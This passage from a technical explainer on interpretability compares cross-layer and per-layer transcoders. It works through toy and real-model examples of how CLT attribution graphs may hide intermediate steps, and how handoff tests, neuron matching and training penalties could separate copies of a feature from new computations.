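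One layer later, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For the 10-million-feature CLT, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the layer and the type of change. A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 whatever its length, so most of the error after one layer comes from its direction. The errors grew considerably over more layers, and the predicted size of a change became much less reliable than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the replacement model freezes the normalisation factors. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the model better, but they were slightly less faithful in these tests.

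Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Broadly similar for both |
| Squared error after one layer | Lower for per-layer transcoders |
| Growth of error after several layers | Slightly faster for the largest per-layer transcoders |

When researchers disturbed the stream between layers, CLTs for language models did not do clearly worse than per-layer transcoders. This is the best evidence against the view that CLTs skip steps everywhere, because they should do clearly worse if they regularly took shortcuts. In the Boolean network, for example, removing e between the layers changes i in the network and in the per-layer transcoders, but not in the CLT, so the same test would immediately reveal the CLT's shortcut.

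However, these results are averages, so a CLT could be faithful for most features and still skip the steps that matter on a particular prompt. Both kinds of transcoder also did badly over long distances, so similar scores may only mean that they make different errors.

Individual steering experiments are less informative than they look. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. When researchers suppress A with attention frozen, B is almost certain to weaken, because the graph's edge from A to B is a fixed linear effect of A's decoder vectors on B's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether C and the word respond as predicted. A CLT graph has shorter paths, so it has fewer of these indirect effects to test, and a graph that has collapsed to direct edges has almost none. The team also usually chose the intervention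 layer that gave the largest effect and often had to push features well below zero to change the output, so a successful experiment supports only the graph's broad structure.

Even so, CLTs don't always lose the intermediate steps of a computation. In Anthropic's best-known example, a CLT graph shows "Texas" features becoming active before the model answers "Austin" to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats this graph as more than a hypothesis because the researchers changed the CLT's features and measured the effect on the original model's output. They found that the intermediate state was present and that changing it changed the answer.

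The shortcuts in such graphs remain uncertain. The joint report found paths from "Dallas" straight to "Austin" in Gemma 2 2B, alongside the path through "Texas". The model may well use both. But a skipped step would also appear in a CLT graph as a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the edge's weight could overstate how often the model goes directly from the city to the capital.

### Merging and shared dictionaries

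The other remedies for repeated features can also hide steps, though not the same ones, depending on what each method treats as one feature. The Boolean network is useful for comparing them because e and h have different directions from i, and i is true on only some of the inputs where e or h is active.

| Method | What it treats as one feature | Effect on the step from e and h to i | Steps it is most likely to hide |
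|---|---|---|---|
| Merging after training | Similar decoder vectors in neighbouring layers | Keeps it | The same concept computed again from other inputs |
| Multi-layer SAE | One direction at every layer | Keeps it | A direction that changes its meaning with depth |
| Crosscoder | Activity on the same tokens | May keep it or replace it with combinations | One concept that always follows from another |
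| CLT | Later writes that an earlier feature can predict | Can lose it | Any later step that an early feature can predict |

Merging lineages by direction would not change the Boolean circuit, since the cosine similarity between e and i is zero. This method fails when two features have the same direction but different causes, such as two "Texas" features, one inferred from "Dallas" and the other from "Houston".

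A crosscoder allows a feature's direction to change from layer to layer, so its risk of hiding computation is closer to that of a CLT. Suppose "Copenhagen" is in the residual stream from layer 1 and the model always adds "Denmark" at layer 6. A single feature can describe both on these tokens, with decoder vectors that point towards "Copenhagen" up to layer 5 and towards a mixture of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" from layer 6 on. Someone looking at the decoder vectors would see one feature whose direction drifts, even though the model has inferred a country from a city. Some of the drift that Lindsey and colleagues saw in their 18-layer crosscoder could have this cause. Other Danish cities make this solution less efficient, because the crosscoder would need a separate feature for each city, whereas one "Denmark" feature could serve them all.

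The methods also differ in how easily a researcher can recover a hidden step. A researcher can undo a merge made after training. But in the Boolean network, the CLT never learned a feature for the second step, so no setting in the graph software could reveal it. Finding that step requires a second set of dictionaries or an experiment on the model itself.

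## How can a repeated copy be told apart from a new computation, and can training keep them separate?

To tell a copy from a new computation, a researcher can compare the directions that two layers write, or what the two features respond to and affect. The strongest test is to stop the later layer from reading the earlier one's output and see whether the model's behavior changes. A small invented model shows what each test can detect.

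### One prompt, two mechanisms

The model has three MLP layers and answers "Austin" to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Layer 3 has a "say Austin" neuron that reads the amount of "Texas" in the residual stream and has an activation of ReLU("Texas" − 1). The first two layers can supply "Texas" by amplification or by a two-step computation:

| Mechanism | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | "Texas" at layer 3 | "say Austin" |
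|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 2 units of "Texas" | Half the "Texas" it reads, so 1 unit | 3 | 2 |
| Two steps | 2 units of "Dallas" | 1.5 times the "Dallas" it reads, as 3 units of "Texas" | 3 | 2 |

A CLT can describe either mechanism with a single layer-1 feature that writes to layers 1 and 2. In both cases, the edge from this feature to "say Austin" has a weight of 3, so the two graphs look the same.

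### Comparing directions

Under amplification, the vectors written by layers 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 1. In the two-step version, the similarity is 0 if "Dallas" and "Texas" have unrelated directions. Researchers can compute this similarity from the weights of per-layer transcoders, so they can check thousands of pairs without running the model.

Lange and colleagues treat largely orthogonal directions in the earlier and later layers as conclusive evidence of a multi-step circuit. That seems too strong, because the crosscoder experiments described earlier suggested that MLPs often relay a feature along a new axis. If layer 2 only moved "Texas" to an orthogonal direction, the similarity would be 0 even though the model had inferred nothing. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a layer that works out "Texas" from "Houston" may write it in the same direction as a layer that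 worked it out from "Dallas".

### Comparing inputs and effects

Replacing "Dallas" with "Houston" in the prompt helps distinguish the two cases. Under amplification, the features in layers 1 and 2 both represent "Texas", so both stay active. In the two-step version, the layer-1 "Dallas" feature becomes inactive, but the layer-2 "Texas" feature stays active if the model has learned that Houston is in Texas.

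The two mechanisms also differ in their direct effects on later features. Under amplification, each unit that layer 1 writes adds 1 to the input of "say Austin". In the two-step version, a unit from layer 1 adds nothing to that input, because "say Austin" doesn't read "Dallas". For per-layer transcoders, these direct effects are the virtual weights that researchers already compute for attribution graphs. Two features should count as copies only if they have similar effects on many later features, since a match on one could be a coincidence.

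An amplifying feature gets its input from the copy before it, while the first copy gets its input from the prompt, so their inputs differ even when the later feature only repeats the earlier one. The comparison should therefore cover only inputs from outside the chain of copies. If layer 2 also takes input from a "Houston" feature that layer 1 does not use, it adds new evidence.

This test fails when two concepts nearly always occur together. If Dallas were the only Texan city in the test prompts, the "Dallas" and "Texas" features would be active on the same text. The test can also give a mixed result for a relayed feature, which has the same inputs as the original but different effects because later layers read only the new direction.

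### Breaking the handoff

Neither comparison shows whether layer 2 depends on what layer 1 wrote. A researcher can test this by subtracting layer 1's vector from the input to layer 2's MLP while leaving it in the residual stream for layer 3. The table also includes cross-layer superposition, in which both layers read the token "Dallas" and build "Texas" in parallel. Here, layer 1 writes 1 unit and layer 2 writes 2.

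| Mechanism | "Texas" at layer 3 before | "Texas" after breaking the handoff | "say Austin" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two steps | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-layer superposition | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Deleting layer 2's whole output would be a worse test. In the superposition case, it would leave only 1 unit of "Texas" and turn off "say Austin", even though layer 2 never used layer 1's result.

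Amplification can also fail the handoff test. If "say Austin" needed more than 2.5 units of "Texas", the 2 units left after breaking the handoff wouldn't be enough. The researcher could multiply the remaining "Texas" by 1.5 just before layer 3. If the answer comes back, layer 2 was only amplifying "Texas". In the two-step version, multiplying can't bring the answer back because there is no "Texas" left.

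Lange and colleagues ran this kind of test in their Boolean network, where it was easy because every value had its own direction. In a language model, directions overlap, so subtracting "Dallas" also removes a little of other features. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much damage any change of that size does. Ameisen and colleagues point out that initially inactive components could also dampen the effect of a perturbation. The test therefore gives weaker evidence when the answer survives a broken handoff than when the answer disappears.

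### Why CLT features are awkward to change

Running these experiments by adding a CLT feature's decoder vectors at every layer counts the feature's effect twice, as in the earlier Copenhagen example. If a researcher tries to double the feature this way in the two-step version, the extra "Dallas" makes layer 2 write 6 units of "Texas", and the researcher adds another 3, for a total of 9 instead of 6. Under amplification, the total would be 7 instead of 6. The excess can compound over more layers.

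Ameisen and colleagues address this with *constrained patching*, which holds the altered MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. With layers 1 and 2 held fixed, the result is the intended 6 units.

However, layer 2 then can't respond to anything. If it also uses "Dallas" to write "Cowboys", the city's football team, doubling "Dallas" should increase "Cowboys" too, but layer 2's fixed output prevents this. The method also can't separate the two mechanisms, because the researcher sets layer 2's contribution by hand and gets 6 units either way. Ending the patch at layer 1 lets layer 2 react. Doubling layer 1's single unit then gives 4 units in total under superposition and 6 under both amplification and the two-step version, so this test identifies superposition but can't separate the other two.

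The last patched layer also matters in real models. In the acronym example that ends in "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups such as "say DA_" in layers 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before the last patched layer reached 13 and then shrink, because a patch that covers the intermediate features stops them from changing.

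This also affects how much weight to give the correlation of 0.72 between influence in the graph and the effects of switching features off. Those tests patched each feature's own layer and the next two. Direct effects within that range are almost certain to match the graph, so some of the agreement probably comes from the method.

The alternative is *iterative patching*, which uses the CLT to recalculate the features at each layer and so includes knock-on effects. However, errors accumulate as the values are repeatedly encoded and decoded. If the CLT has skipped the step from "Dallas" to "Texas", iterative patching will also skip it. A safer handoff test is to change the input to the model's real layer 2, using a direction from a per-layer transcoder.

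### Is the repeated feature really in that layer?

A separate question is whether a repeat corresponds to anything in the model or is an accident of training the dictionary. The neuron features found by Shabalin and Piotrowski help answer this, because each matches a single MLP neuron with a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7. The neuron's activation is also a good predictor of when the feature is active, although the feature is typically active only about a third as often as the neuron.

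In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features make up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but account for most activations. They also make up at least 40% of late-layer nodes in attribution graphs for eight of nine transcoders, and about 38% for the ninth.

Suppose seven layers each have a Copenhagen feature, and each feature matches a neuron in its own layer. Those seven neurons exist whether or not anyone trains a transcoder, so each copy is a real part of its layer. The copies may still be redundant in meaning, because a neuron can amplify an existing concept instead of computing a new one. A researcher can reasonably draw the seven as one node, but that doesn't mean only one layer contributed.

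Neuron features also account for nearly all of the similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two is about 0.3 for a whole transcoder. It is also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features together.

Retraining gives a less clear-cut result. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts and counted the features that appeared in both:

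| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Also neuron features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

In the largest dictionary, about half of the reproducible features don't match a single neuron, but some of these may be combinations of neurons. For a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red", one feature's decoder has a similarity of 0.73 to a single neuron and 0.85 to a mixture of four. The neurons respond to various unrelated words, but the feature's strongest activations are all on "red". So a repeat that doesn't match a neuron isn't necessarily an artefact.

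An arithmetic experiment on Llama 3.1 8B points the same way. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same subspace, and removed their contributions from the MLP's output:

| Features removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 63 that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| 24 that match less closely | No noticeable change |
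| All 87 | 30.6% |

They regard the 24 weaker features as artefacts of training. Yet removing these along with the other 63 lowers performance by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. The two groups may partly compensate for each other, in which case removing only the 24 would make them look useless even though they matter. Tests on repeated features have the same weakness if they remove only one copy at a time.

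For CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured what share of each feature's squared decoder length goes to later layers. The Copenhagen feature from earlier, with decoder lengths of 4, 1, 1 and 2, has a share of 6/22, or 27%. In the two CLTs they studied, features with higher shares matched neurons less closely, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across layers and models. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

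The correlation could also arise if every later write is a true copy. A feature that stands for neurons in several layers has to suit all of them, so its encoder may not match any one neuron closely. The correlation shows that the features replacing the most layers are the hardest to tie to particular neurons, but those features still need a handoff test.

### Penalties and limits on what a feature can write

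Changing the sparsity penalty might help training keep copies and computations separate. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* attributes shortcuts to this penalty, and Lange and colleagues think the most promising change is to have it sum the lengths of each feature's decoder vectors, as the 2024 crosscoders did. They haven't trained a cross-layer transcoder this way.

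In Hansen's informal trial on Qwen 3, summing barely changed the spread of L0. It also widened the range of decoder lengths and activation sizes, which made it harder to set the constant inside the tanh. He suggested adding another penalty on decoder lengths. BluelightAI's *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* presents dictionaries for two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models could behave differently. L0 is also only an indirect sign of skipped steps.

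A stricter version could apply the tanh to each layer's write separately. If the activation and each decoder length are 1, the penalty for writing to 16 layers would be 12.19, the same as for 16 separate features. This would remove the reduction in penalty for shortcuts, but also for merging an amplification chain. A penalty based only on length doesn't depend on whether layer 2 is adding more "Texas" or writing it for the first time.

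Forcing each feature to write in the same direction at every layer would stop a "Dallas" feature from writing "Texas". The joint report's CLT with tied decoders did roughly this and performed poorly, but the report didn't test whether it skipped fewer steps.

Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write to only a few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT has 3,240 decoder matrices, and limiting each feature to five layers reduces that to about 400. In the earlier Qwen3-8B example, with 36 layers, the same limit would reduce the CLT from about 94 billion parameters to 28 billion.

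The limit would cause some repetition because an amplification chain across 17 layers would need at least four features instead of one, though still far fewer than 17. The limit would prevent long jumps, which Lange and colleagues think account for many of the harmful cases, but layer 1 could still write layer 2's "Texas" in the invented model. Lindsey and colleagues tried windows on crosscoders and measured the loss, but they did not measure whether the circuits were faithful.

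Another proposal is to penalise large differences in L0 between layers. The closest test is the Per-Layer TopK method of Zhuo and colleagues, which gives every layer the same number of active features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But equal L0 doesn't guarantee faithful circuits. Layer 2 could use its active features for other concepts while the layer-1 feature kept writing "Texas". Lange and colleagues also warn that a layer with little to compute might learn spurious features to reach the required number.

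### Tying features to the model's own mechanism

Lange and colleagues would also like to reward features whose activations follow the neurons in each layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski have tried related ideas, but only with transcoders for a single layer:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron initialisation | Starts each encoder vector close to a neuron's direction | Encoders with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92% |
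| Neuron Feature Transcoder | Lets a feature activate only when its assigned neuron is among the most active | Unexplained variance rose by 2.6 percentage points |
| Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss | Pushes each feature's weights towards a combination of a few neurons | Little cost to reconstruction |

The 92% partly reflects initialization, because those encoders started near neurons and many features barely move during training. Still, the experiments show that a transcoder can stay close to the MLP's neurons and reconstruct the MLP's output almost as well.

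Applying this to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would require tying the encoders, and the loss would also have to connect each later write to neurons in the layer that makes it. With only the encoders tied, a feature tied to a "Dallas" neuron in layer 1 could still write "Texas" at layer 2.

*Jacobian matching* aims at the mechanism more directly, by penalising differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. Computing the full matrices would be very expensive, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors $v$:

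$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|_2^2.$$

In his absolute-value network, this removed the feature that had memorised a repeated input, although a few remaining features were still slightly off. He tested it only in this toy model. A transcoder might match the MLP's Jacobian artificially by learning barely active features with large weights. A perfect match may not even be desirable, because superposition probably blurs the Jacobian.

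For a CLT, the method would act as a handoff test during training. In the two-step version of the invented model, each extra unit of "Dallas" at layer 2's input makes the real MLP write 1.5 more units of "Texas". A CLT that has skipped the step has no feature in layer 2, so its response is zero and the loss would penalise the difference. But under amplification, the real layer 2 adds half a unit of "Texas" for each extra unit in its input, while a CLT that has merged the copies also has zero response, so the loss would penalise it too. Matching every layer's Jacobian would therefore discourage useful merging along with harmful shortcuts, and push the CLT back towards per-layer transcoders.

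### Choosing a graph

Until a training method can separate copies from new computations, the choice of graph depends on the claim. A cross-layer graph is the better starting point for finding which concepts lead to an answer, especially if paths in a per-layer graph keep ending in error nodes. A per-layer graph is better for claims about the order of steps, or for planning an intervention at a particular layer. Researchers who lack the resources to train a CLT can also use a per-layer graph and merge obvious copies in the display.

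Some claims need both, especially claims that something is absent. If a cross-layer graph suggests that a model has memorised an answer, a researcher should look for intermediate features in a per-layer graph before accepting that conclusion. If the researcher finds one, a close match to a neuron would make the feature more credible, and breaking the handoff would show whether the answer depends on it. Such a claim usually depends on only a few edges, so the experiment is manageable.
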